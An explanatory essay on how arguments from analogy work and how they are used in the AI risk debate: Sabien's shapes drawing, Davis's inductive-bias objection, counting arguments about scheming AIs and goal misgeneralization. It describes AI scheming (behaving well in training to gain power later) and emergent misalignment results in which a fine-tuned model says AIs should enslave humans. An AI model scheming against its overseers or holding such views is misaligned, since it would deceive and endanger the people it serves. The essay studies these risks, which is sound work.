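# Analogies in the debate over AI risk: what they explain, what they leave out and how to judge them

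## How an argument from analogy works

An analogy compares two things, or two systems of things, and points out ways in which they are alike. Analogies are common in the debate over AI risk, which is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could escape human control and do enormous harm, up to human extinction. Nobody has yet built the machines that worry people most, so there is little direct evidence of how they would behave, and writers on every side draw comparisons with familiar things. Some compare the making of an AI system to natural selection, or its first release to the launch of a space probe. Others have compared AI to a lion cub, and still others to a golden retriever.

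Many of the analogies now in dispute come from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The book argues that if anyone uses methods like today's to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at almost every kind of mental work), everyone on Earth will die.

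Four technical terms recur in the argument over that thesis. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train most current systems by *gradient descent*, in which a program measures the network's error on training data, slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce that error, and repeats this many times. *Generalization* is how the trained system behaves on inputs that were not in the training data. Many functions can fit the same data but give different outputs on other inputs, so the data alone doesn't determine how a system will generalize. Every learning method tends to produce some of these functions rather than others, and that tendency is its *inductive bias*.

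### The form of the argument

An analogy uses a familiar thing, the source case, to explain another, the target case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha reduces the argument to three lines. The source case resembles the target case in certain known respects, P. The source case also has a feature Q. Therefore the target case has Q too, or something similar. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, so the argument can support its conclusion but not prove it. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned this way in 1785 about life on other planets. Like the Earth, they circle the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and several have moons. Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have inhabitants too.

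Anyone checking such an argument has to list which part of the source case stands for which part of the target case. This list is called the mapping. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, set out her mappings as two-column tables. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces the simplest one, drawn up as if by someone wondering whether there are humans on the moon. Both the Earth and the moon are spherical, and known similarities like this make up the *positive analogy*. The Earth has an atmosphere and the moon has none, which is part of the *negative analogy*, the known differences, or disanalogies. The Earth has humans, but the person drawing up the table does not know whether the moon does. Hesse called the features still in doubt the *neutral analogy*.

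Scientists get new questions from the neutral analogy, the possible similarities they have not yet confirmed or ruled out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of billiard balls and gas molecules. Both have mass and only the balls have colors, but a physicist would have to find out whether molecules scatter off one another as the balls do. Niels Bohr's model of the atom did well with hydrogen, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its neutral analogies turned out to be negative for atoms with more than one electron.

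Hesse gave some weight to the number of similarities and differences in an analogy, but also to the causal links within each column. In a passage that Norton (2011) quotes in full in *Analogy*, she says that the argument about the moon is strong if the shared properties help to cause the presence of humans on Earth, and weak or invalid if the differences tend to prevent humans on the moon. By that standard, the moon's lack of air is almost enough on its own to defeat the argument, and adding that both bodies are solid and opaque and have mountains would not help.

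### Relations, and what they are worth

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) asked what people carry over when they understand an analogy. She distinguished attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). She claimed that an analogy transfers relations and discards attributes. In the proportion 3:6::2:4, the relation is "twice as great as". The proportion 3:6::200:400 is just as apt, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Likewise, someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

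Some relations carry over in an analogy more readily than others. When the solar system is compared to an atom, the sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner argued that this is because mass belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion, in which a change to one member changes the rest, while temperature is not part of that system. She called the preference for connected systems *systematicity*. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) still defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

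This theory describes how people interpret analogies, but a comparison can be easy to interpret and still be a poor guide to the facts. Its structure doesn't show whether a shared feature makes the conclusion more or less likely. Bartha gives a counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Biologists have found microbes in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is freezing, like Antarctica, whereas Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer. Antarctica is therefore a more systematic match for present-day Mars than for ancient Mars. But cold works against life, so the extra similarity makes the conclusion less likely.

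### Bartha's two demands

Under Bartha's own proposal, anyone who argues from an analogy must first say what connects P to Q in the source case, whether that is a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. Bartha calls this *prior association*. The arguer must then give reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, and in particular that no critical difference blocks it. A difference is critical when it removes something the connection relies on. Bartha calls this second condition *potential for generalization*, using the word in a different sense from the one in machine learning.

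In Bartha's example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so by analogy the cube should have the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, so judging the analogy requires examining the proof for rectangles. For sides x and y, 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)². A given perimeter fixes x + y, so the area xy is largest when x = y. The proof relies on the fact that two positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, and the same is true of three positive numbers. A box with edges x, y and z has faces of area xy, yz and zx. Their sum is half the surface area, which is fixed, and their product is (xyz)², the square of the volume. The volume is therefore largest when the three faces are equal in area, which makes the box a cube. The extra dimension is a real difference, but it doesn't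 affect the fact that the proof relies on.

Outside mathematics the check is much harder. Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones, and he cites several that looked excellent at the time but failed. Heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones much as a fluid would, so physicists treated it as a conserved substance until James Joule and others showed that it can be converted into work. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, so physicists supposed that light waves must also have a medium, the ether, an idea they largely abandoned after Einstein. Norton remarks that a warning against weak analogies would hardly have helped an early nineteenth-century scientist, because these analogies were strong on the evidence of the day. In his view, some fact about the target case has to justify the inference, and people discover such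 facts by investigating that case.

That seems right, and it means that Bartha's demands only show which link matters. Evidence is still needed to tell whether that link holds in the target case.

### The deciding feature

A critical difference is easiest to overlook when it involves something missing from the source case. Suppose a conclusion about the target case depends on three features, a, b and v. In the source case, a and b can vary, but v is fixed or absent. A listener reasoning from the source case can work out what would happen with more of a or less of b, but not what would happen if v changed. When a critic then objects that "v is different here", nothing in the analogy corresponds to the objection, and the listener may well hear it as a quibble or a change of subject.

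A *deciding feature* is a feature of the target case that the disputed conclusion depends on. All three features in this schematic example are deciding features, and v is the one that makes the analogy fail.

Gentner's account helps to explain why the gap is hard to notice. Under her rules, people carry relations from the source case to the target case, so they don't transfer features that exist only in the target. Bartha's general version of Hesse's table has a row for features that are true of the target and false of the source, but people can fill it in only with information from the target case.

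An analogy can leave things out and still support its conclusion. Engineers study the airflow around a car by putting a small wooden model in a wind tunnel. The model copies the car's shape but not its material, which is fine for studying airflow. The same model would be useless in a crash test, where the result depends heavily on the material. Hesse held that an acceptable analogy must have no "essential" differences, and Bartha replied in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that what counts as essential varies with the argument. So the complaint that an analogy leaves something out is incomplete until the critic names the conclusion and shows how it depends on the missing thing.

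### A cut pipe and a cut wire

Teachers often explain electric current as water in a pipe. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, illustrate their definitions with a version of it, "An electric circuit is like a plumbing system". The mapping is short:

| Water in a pipe | Current in a wire |
|---|---|
| Difference in pressure between the ends | Voltage between the ends |
| Volume of water passing each second | Current |
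| The pipe's resistance to flow | Electrical resistance |
| Cut the pipe and water spills out | Cut the wire and … ? |

In the first three rows, the analogy rests on two laws with the same mathematical form. For smooth, slow flow, the pressure difference equals the rate of flow times a constant, and in an ordinary metal wire, the voltage equals the current times a constant. This shared form makes it an excellent analogy by Gentner's standard.

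A listener who knows pipes but has never handled a wire will expect electricity to run out of the end of a cut wire. In fact, the current in the circuit stops and no electricity runs out. The listener's mistake comes from causal knowledge about water, the kind of knowledge that Gentner's theory predicts people will carry across. Gentner used a similar piece of knowledge, that a punctured vessel of water leaks, in discussing how people understand the flow of heat out of a house.

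Water spills from a cut pipe because air gives way to it, but charge stays in a cut wire because air is a very good insulator at household voltages. The listener can imagine a higher pressure or a narrower pipe and get a bigger or smaller spill, but in all the plumbing the listener has ever seen, the surroundings let the water out. A different source case would leave room for the objection. If water runs through a channel bored in solid rock, breaking the channel means plugging it with rock, and the water stops.

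The same example shows how this complaint differs from two others that people easily confuse with it.

*The source case is misdescribed.* Suppose someone argues that doubling the voltage across a wire doubles the current because doubling the pressure in a household pipe doubles the flow. The claim about pipes is false when the flow is turbulent, as it often is in household plumbing, but the claim about the wire is true as long as the wire does not heat up much. A flaw in the analogy removes one reason to believe the conclusion but does not show that the conclusion is false.

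*The mapping is wrong.* Someone may have all the facts about pipes right but match voltage with the flow of water instead of its pressure, and so conclude that a wall socket with nothing plugged into it has no voltage. Matching voltage with pressure corrects the mistake, because a closed tap still has pressure behind it, just as an unused socket still has voltage.

*A deciding feature is missing.* The listener who expects a leak has described pipes correctly and paired everything correctly, so describing pipes more carefully will not help. Someone has to explain wires and air directly or find another source case.

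To make this last objection, the critic has to show that v affects the conclusion and that v differs in the target case. Pointing out that wires are thinner than pipes does neither. A defender can also grant the difference and argue that the conclusion holds whatever the value of v. In practice, critics often skip these steps and offer a *rival analogy*, a second comparison for the same target case that suggests a different conclusion. The contrast can draw attention to v, because v has different values in the two source cases, but it cannot show which value v has in the target case.

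### Persuading and evaluating

The harm a missing feature does depends on how the speaker uses the analogy. In *use for persuasion*, the speaker holds the claim on other grounds and uses the analogy to get an audience to understand or accept it. For example, a physics teacher who says that current is like water already knows how circuits behave. If a student expects current to leak from a cut wire as water leaks from a cut pipe, the teacher can correct the mistake, because the teacher did not learn about circuits from the analogy.

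*Use for evaluation* means using an analogy to find out whether a claim is true, or how likely it is. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, crooked path and sulfurous smell. He knew that pointed metal attracted the fluid, but not whether it would attract lightning. The twelve similarities made this seem probable to him, and he concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Franklin could test his guess, but often no test is possible, at least for the moment. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically argue by analogy in domains they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

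Even someone who uses an analogy to evaluate a claim may have a modest aim. Bartha distinguishes giving a claim some degree of probability from showing that it deserves investigation. Charles Darwin seems to have had mainly the second aim in mind when he wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection "in some very slight degree, in itself probable". He then based his case on the large number of facts that the hypothesis could explain.

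An author and a reader may use the same analogy differently. The author may have reached a conclusion through technical argument and offer the comparison only as an illustration, while a reader who never sees that argument takes the comparison as the evidence. Such a reader may not know where the comparison fails, just as someone who knows only water pipes might assume that wires leak electricity if no teacher corrects them.

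## Shapes that pass the same tests: an analogy for what training leaves open

Duncan Sabien wrote the essay *Deadly by Default* for readers new to the technical arguments about AI risk, and he wanted it to be something "a smart high-schooler could follow". He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but presents the essay as his own view. He explains that developers test many candidate systems, keep the ones that behave well and build on those, because they can't simply install a goal by typing in a line of code that means "give honest answers".

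Sabien illustrates the result with a drawing. Teal lines stand for the tests, and a black shape that fits them stands for the AI the developers had in mind. He then draws several more black shapes that fit the lines about equally well but differ from the first and from one another. A system that passes every test may therefore be very unlike the intended one, and the difference may not show until the system meets a situation the tests did not cover.

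Sabien argues that drawing the lines better would not remove the uncertainty. Even if the developers drew a closed outline, leaving the shape no room to grow outward, it could still grow off the screen into a third dimension or shatter inward, and nobody could be sure of having closed off every possibility.

### From a drawing to a probability

The drawing suggests that training will probably produce a shape the developers didn't want, because many shapes fit the lines and very few of them are what the developers wanted. This is a *counting argument*, which holds that an outcome is likely because most of the possibilities consistent with the evidence are of that kind. Sabien comes close to stating it when he writes that any particular goal is "a very small target in a very large space" and that "the only constraint on the AI's shape is the tests".

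The claim that many shapes fit is hard to deny, because the training data alone doesn't determine how a system will generalize. But even if most of those shapes are of one kind, it doesn't follow that training will probably produce that kind. That depends on how training picks among them. If it picks blindly, like someone taking a ball from a bag, the proportion of shapes of that kind is the probability of getting one. But the proportion is a poor guide if training strongly favors some shapes over others. The drawing shows the shapes but not how one is picked, so readers have to imagine that part, and a blind pick is the easiest to imagine.

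### Davis's objection

Sabien quoted the passage in an online discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, while answering a separate objection about selective breeding. The writer Zack M. Davis then objected to the drawing itself.

Davis's objection starts from how a neural network stores what it has learned. Many different settings of its parameters compute the same function, or nearly the same one. Simple functions have more of these settings than complicated ones, either because they need fewer of the parameters, which leaves the rest free to vary, or because they still work when some parameters are slightly off. Among functions that fit the data, simple ones therefore take up larger regions of the space of possible settings, and gradient descent finds larger regions more easily. To a first approximation, he said, training finds the simplest function that fits the data, even though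 the network could represent astronomically many others.

If this account is right, the number of black shapes hardly matters, but it does matter whether the simplest shape that fits the teal lines is the one the developers wanted. Davis said that this was what Sabien had to explain. A reader can imagine the drawing with more lines or fewer, but nothing in it makes one fitting shape more likely than another. The drawing leaves out inductive bias, just as comparing a wire to a water pipe leaves out the air that insulates a cut wire.

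Davis still called the situation terrifying and thought it quite probable that everyone would die. He thought the problem was that "we don't know what teal shape to draw", meaning that developers don't know which training data would lead to the behavior they want. That is a different problem from training that might produce almost any shape.

### Four rules for a mail filter

A made-up example shows how much an inductive bias can change the odds. Suppose a developer trains a program to filter e-mail using three yes-or-no facts about each message: whether the sender is known, whether there is an attachment and whether a virus scan came back clean. There are eight possible inputs. The developer wants the program to admit mail from known senders unless it has an attachment and fails the scan.

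The training data contains six of the eight inputs, each with the right answer. The two missing inputs are a known sender whose attachment fails the scan and an unknown sender whose attachment passes. The program could admit or block each of these, so 2 × 2 = 4 functions fit the data perfectly.

A common way to express a preference for simplicity is to weight each function by 2 to the power of minus its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Each extra bit halves the weight. The lengths in the table are invented, but their order is plausible.

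| Rule | Known sender, fails scan | Unknown sender, passes scan | Length | Equal counting | Weighted by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit known senders | Admit | Block | 3 bits | 25% | 92.8% |
| Admit known senders unless an attachment fails the scan (intended) | Block | Block | 8 bits | 25% | 2.9% |
| Admit known senders and any attachment that passes the scan | Admit | Admit | 8 bits | 25% | 2.9% |
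| Go by the scan if there is an attachment, otherwise by the sender | Block | Admit | 9 bits | 25% | 1.4% |

The weights are 1/8, 1/256, 1/256 and 1/512, or 64, 2, 2 and 1 parts out of 69. Training therefore produces the rule that admits all known senders about 93% of the time, and the slightly more complicated rule the developer wanted about 3% of the time. Equal counting gave each rule 25%. Nearly every training run produces a filter that makes no mistakes on the training data but then lets in viruses from people the user knows.

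So the bias makes the outcome easy to predict, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because whether the outcome is good still depends on whether the simplest rule is the intended one.

The example also supports Davis's emphasis on the data. If the developer adds one message from a known sender with an infected attachment, marked "block", two of the four rules no longer fit, including the simplest. The intended rule then has 2 of the remaining 3 parts, or 67%. But the developer has to realize that this message is the one to add. With eight possible inputs, anyone can find the gap by listing them all, but nobody can list every input for a system that has to deal with the whole world.

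The length of each rule depends on the language used to write it. A language with one short word for "an attachment that fails the scan" would bring the intended rule much closer in length to the simplest one. In a real network, the architecture and training method play the role of the language, so people can't tell which rules are simple for the network from which ones seem simple to them.

### Does simple mean safe?

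Sabien had expected someone to bring up simplicity. He answered by imagining shapes that all look like the simple black one on the screen but differ in a third dimension that nobody is watching. He had just made the same point about selective breeding, using the example of tigers' color.

On its own, this doesn't rescue the counting argument, because a preference for simple shapes would apply in the third dimension too. A solid that looks like a plain disk from the front but has a tangle of spikes behind it is not simple. But the reply shows how a simple shape could be the wrong one. A ball, a cylinder and a cone are all simple solids, and a slice through any of them can be a disk. If the developers want a ball and training favors cylinders, they will get a cylinder every time, and every test on the screen will show a perfect disk.

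Sabien also thought Davis was making too much of the bias. He accepted that it was real and a reason for some hope, but a "bias toward" simple functions did not seem strong enough to him to remove the problem. He cared more about who bears the burden of proof. The only sane starting assumption, he said, is that we don't know how to choose the right data, and people who say otherwise should have to show that they have constrained everything that matters, much as in computer security. He thought they had not begun to show this.

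Joe, a colleague who also joined the discussion, asked why a simple function should be a safe one. He could see from the research Davis cited that AIs would be efficient, but not that they would be nice. He said nobody knows what the simplest function that fits future training data would be, so he saw no reason to expect one that people could live with. He added that a shape that looks weird and complicated to us might follow from a simple pattern in the data that we had failed to notice.

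Davis agreed that this can happen and gave an example. Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them while a person sees nothing wrong. As Davis reported, Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the cause is often a pattern in the training images that does help predict the label, but that people don't notice or use. Davis considered this a different problem from a multitude of arbitrary shapes, because the data itself supports the pattern, even though the classifier's makers didn't intend it to learn that pattern.

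He also partly answered Joe's question by saying that people can look at the data to find out what the simplest function that fits it is like. He said today's language models are fairly safe because they learn mostly from text that people wrote and produce similar text. He did not extend this argument to future models. Once AIs train other AIs on AI-generated text faster than anyone can check, looking at the data will no longer reassure anyone, and developers may unknowingly reward the wrong things. Joe pointed out that most companies seem to plan to train AIs this way, so people would lose this reassurance when they most needed it.

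By the end, all three accepted that training favors simple functions, and none thought that anyone knows how to choose data that would give a superintelligence good values. Sabien said he had become slightly less confident in his essay and would in future distinguish more clearly between the claim that we don't know which teal shape to draw and the claim that even a perfect teal shape would not be enough. Davis does not accept the second claim as the drawing presents it. He expects the danger to come more from developers who train for the wrong thing than from systems that fail to learn what they were trained for.

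### A parody, and an answer to it

The same dispute had already arisen over a more careful counting argument. In his report *Scheming AIs*, the AI safety researcher Joseph Carlsmith asked how likely an AI is to *scheme*, or behave well during training in order to gain power later. An honest system needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since almost any such goal gives it a reason to score well. In this sense, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that score well.

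In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody. A network that generalizes has to compute fairly specific functions, while a network that only memorizes its training examples can do anything on new inputs. According to the parody, there are therefore more ways to memorize than to generalize, so training should nearly always produce memorizers.

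One worked example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. About 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 functions correctly answer all 992 problems in the training set. The share of these functions that also get at least half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on those 992 problems generalize to new ones.

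Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope point to work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found such functions by rewarding a network for failing on problems outside its training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. On one test where guessing gives 50%, they scored below 53%, while an ordinary network scored 98.5%. The parameters of the bad networks were often close to those of the good ones, yet ordinary training avoids the bad functions.

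Belrose and Pope think the mistake is using the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possible outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives everything a probability of 50%. They concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

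The parody defeats any argument that a trained model will probably have some property just because most functions that fit the training data have it. A reader who takes Sabien's drawing at face value could easily make that inference. But the parody does not support a figure as low as 0.1%.

Carlsmith replied under the essay that people who know nothing about a choice may reasonably give some weight to counts, even if counts sometimes mislead them. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be strange for someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes to feel sure that he did not eat Chinese food. Now suppose we learn that last week he could choose among 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. A count would have misled us there, but we learn little from that about what he ate on Saturday.

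Carlsmith added that anyone arguing from "networks don't just memorize" to "networks won't scheme" has to say what training favors and then show that schemers lack it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but a schemer's goal might be quite simple. He also admitted that his argument was not rigorous and thought that good evidence about inductive bias could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

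### Counting programs

Another commenter in the same discussion argued that a counting argument can take simplicity into account by counting programs instead of functions. Suppose every possible program is an endless string of random zeros and ones. If a rule takes 3 bits to state, one string in 8 begins with it. If a rule takes 8 bits, one string in 256 does. More programs therefore begin with simple rules, so this method correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

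The commenter then applied this count to deception and again found reason to worry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specifying an aligned goal takes 10 bits, while specifying that a goal is long-term takes 7 bits and specifying which long-term goal it is takes 5 more. Each long-term goal then takes 12 bits and is a quarter as likely as the aligned one. But 5 bits distinguish 32 such goals, so if all of them lead to scheming, a schemer is eight times as likely as an aligned system. A preference for simplicity can therefore favor the aligned goal over each rival and still make misalignment the more likely result.

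The conclusion depends on the lengths, and it reverses if specifying "long-term" takes more bits than specifying the aligned goal. Critics in the discussion also doubted that we can learn anything about neural networks by reasoning about random programs, and the commenter agreed that real networks' biases are not purely toward simplicity. Nobody has measured these lengths for a real network, and it is not obvious that a network has a separate, measurable part for its goal.

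In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges makes the broader charge that MIRI's whole case rests on counting. Gyges compares it to the creationist claim that proteins could not have evolved because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work. Evolution altered proteins that already worked, rather than drawing new ones at random from all possible proteins. For example, the proteins we use to see red and green are about 96% alike. AI developers likewise start from human data and existing systems, not from all possible minds.

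That is a fair reply to anyone who treats an AI as a random mind, but it is weaker against Sabien's drawing, which includes only shapes that already fit the tests. The mail filter learned the wrong rule even though a person had labeled its training data correctly. Gyges agrees that careless developers could cause a disaster and denies only that they inevitably will.

### How predictable is generalization?

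Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that developers who trained a powerful AI twice might get different preferences each time. Davis thinks the evidence points the other way, and he cited two findings. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues showed that one can move gradually from the parameters of one trained network to those of another without passing through settings that perform badly. In 2022, Moschella and colleagues found that networks trained on different data can arrange what they learn so similarly that one can use another's internal representations without further training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) conjectures that this similarity will increase as models grow and train on more varied data and tasks, because they all model the same reality.

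Similar representations do not guarantee similar behavior, though. Two mail filters could represent the sender, the attachment and the scan in the same way and still apply different rules. Experiments that compare how networks behave on unfamiliar inputs are more direct evidence in the dispute.

*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, from the Kempner Institute, describes an experiment in which 50 small networks were trained on each of several tasks involving memory, decisions and pattern generation. Networks trained on harder tasks behaved more alike on inputs unlike their training data, although their parameters differed more. This favors Davis, since harder tests leave fewer shapes that fit, and networks with very different parameters can compute much the same function.

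Other experiments gave results closer to Sabien's drawing. DeepMind (2017) found that networks with the same score on a test of learning from a single example differed in how much they relied on an object's shape. Their training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes their starting values and other chance elements. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports a larger experiment, with over 1,000 agents trained to reach a goal object in a simple maze and more than 10 million trial runs. When the agents had to choose between an object of the right color and one of the right shape, many chose the color match, because they had learned to detect the goal through an arbitrary color channel of the image. A new random seed could change an agent's preference, and some behaviors appeared in only about 1 agent in 500.

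These results are compatible. Nothing in the maze training separated color from shape, so it left that choice open, while the harder tasks in the Kempner experiments left less open. If this explanation is right, generalization is fairly predictable where the data constrains it tightly, but otherwise depends partly on luck. A company that trains a large model only once could also easily miss a 1-in-500 outlier.

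Training a large language model on a narrow task can unexpectedly change its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

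A model that wrote bad code and was otherwise unchanged would have fitted the 6,000 examples just as well, but training often produced something more like a general bad character. The comparison with the security class complicates Davis's advice to look at the data. The code was the same in both cases and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed, so someone who inspected the code alone would not have predicted the difference.

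In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues then asked why training produces the broad change instead of a narrow one. They trained models on bad medical advice and tried to produce one that gave bad advice only about medicine. They succeeded when they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other subjects, but when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back toward general misalignment. The general solution fitted the data better than the narrow one for the same size of change in the parameters, and random disturbances harmed it less.

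Davis says gradient descent tends to find solutions with similar properties, so the result supports his view that training has regular tendencies that people can study. It also gives Joe's question some force, because here training tended toward the worse solution. However, the developers deliberately supplied bad examples in these experiments, so the results do not show that training also tends toward a bad solution when the examples are good.

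### Writing for the public

Davis also worried that Sabien, by writing for outsiders, now spent his effort on eloquent allegories and had no time left for the explanation that would convince experts. MIRI wants a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, and Davis thought the support of skeptical experts would help get one. Sabien replied that he had believed everything in his essay when he wrote it and still did. He said he would never tell people something false in the hope of leading them to a correct belief.

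Joe's defense was that he thought his time was better spent on politicians and the public, whom intuition can sway, than on experts, who are hard to convince even after many rounds of debate. He still wanted his arguments to hold up under scrutiny. But as far as he could see, leaving out simplicity didn't make Sabien's account untrue or misleading, since developers still choose the data and probably still get an AI they didn't intend.

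Davis answered with a syllogism: all squares are quadrilaterals, all rectangles are quadrilaterals, therefore all squares are rectangles. The premises and the conclusion are all true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. He also had a practical reason for caring, because which rules belong in a treaty depends on which training methods are dangerous, and a picture in which every method might produce anything doesn't help identify them.

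Davis is right on this point, even for a general audience. The drawing illustrates something true and useful, that passing a test doesn't show what a system will do elsewhere. But someone who fears AI because so many shapes fit the lines will lose that reason when they learn that training favors simple shapes, and they may conclude that the danger is gone too.

The missing idea, inductive bias, doesn't need much mathematics. Davis thought that even middle schoolers could learn about it, and suggested the example of a box behind a tree. In the textbook version, a picture shows a tree trunk with part of a box sticking out on each side, at the same height and in the same color. Either one box or two matching boxes would explain the picture, but almost everyone says that there is one. A child who understands this can also see that the guess might be wrong if the yard belongs to someone who keeps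 boxes in pairs.

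## Natural selection, dog breeding and childhood: three comparisons for training

Sabien's drawing is about which system training will produce. The fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", makes a related argument about what that system will want. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Yudkowsky and Soares use a cautionary tale about human evolution to answer the natural idea that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI.

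The comparison with natural selection relies largely on examples about food. Ancestors who sought out energy-rich food left more descendants, so people today like sugar, fat and salt. But according to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people often prefer ice cream to salted bear fat with honey, which has more calories, and some deliberately eat sucralose, a sweetener with almost none. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sweet and fatty things once led people to eat healthily, but the invention of Oreos and Doritos turned a small gap between what people wanted and what was good for them into a large one. Condoms created a similar gap between sex and reproduction.

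The argument doesn't require evolution to have a purpose. Genes spread when their carriers left more descendants. This process eventually produced humans, who can understand it, yet hardly anyone who learns about it decides to have as many children as possible. People want food, sex, company and the welfare of their families. When they had few options, these wants led to much the same behavior as a wish for descendants would have. Technology then gave people ways to satisfy these wants without leaving more descendants. Training likewise favors whatever behavior scores well, and it could leave an AI with any motives that go along with good scores. An AI that later gains far more options might satisfy those motives in ways its developers never wanted, even if it understands exactly what they wanted, just as people who understand evolution may still use contraception.

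The book concludes that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote and attack this passage in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They published the essay on the blog of Mechanize, a company they founded, which builds training environments for AI developers and would lose business if AI development were halted.

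The mapping looks like this:

| | Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Objective | Leaving more descendants | Low error or high reward in training |
| Thing adjusted | The genome | The network's parameters |
| Resulting motives | A taste for sugar, sexual desire, love of one's children | Whatever motives went along with good scores |
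| New environment | Supermarkets and contraception | A world in which the AI has far more power |

Nobody has yet observed the last two entries on the right for a superintelligence, so they belong to what Hesse called the neutral analogy. The first row has some mathematical support, and most of the dispute is about the other rows. Oly Sourbut worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and *Genes did misalignment first*, a defense of the comparison, refers to them.

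### How far people have strayed

Some critics dispute the claim that people don't want what natural selection favored. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an online essay, argues that most people roughly do, because they want the future to contain people much like themselves. In this context, it argues, spreading one's genes means having children who inherit one's traits. Extra copies of the DNA molecule don't count, which is why cells don't fill up with them, although they would be easy to make. The essay also suggests that our mixed drives led to industry and so to a population explosion, and that a stronger urge to reproduce might not have increased our numbers more. One reader replied that nobody could measure that, but that births can be counted, and people have far fewer children than they could.

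People also limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Farmers, who can put children to work, tend to have larger families than foragers, for whom children are a burden. If people have always weighed children against other things, condoms gave them another way to act on a preference they already had.

The comparison in the objective row is also weak. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became better camouflaged than pale ones and came to outnumber them. When the air cleared, pale moths became common again. Selection favored opposite traits at different times, whereas a developer can keep the same objective for a whole training run.

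These corrections make people look less wayward than the book suggests, but sucralose is still a real example of a mismatch between what a process selected for and what its products want. The taste for sweetness that once led people to calories now leads some of them to a powder with hardly any.

### A breeder who chooses

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately, while nobody chose what natural selection would favor. He proposed animal breeding as a better analogy, which he thought suggested "a different and much more tentative conclusion".

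Christiano considered what would happen if someone bred people for friendliness and corrigibility, the willingness to let others correct them or switch them off. He thought these people would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behavior we see in humans today. If the smartest of the friendly ones carefully ran the breeding program at every stage, he thought it might keep working until people's abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

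Christiano still expected the breeding to fail at some point, and in the same essay he wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. But his comparison raises the question of how capable the animals can become before breeding stops working, which the comparison with natural selection does not.

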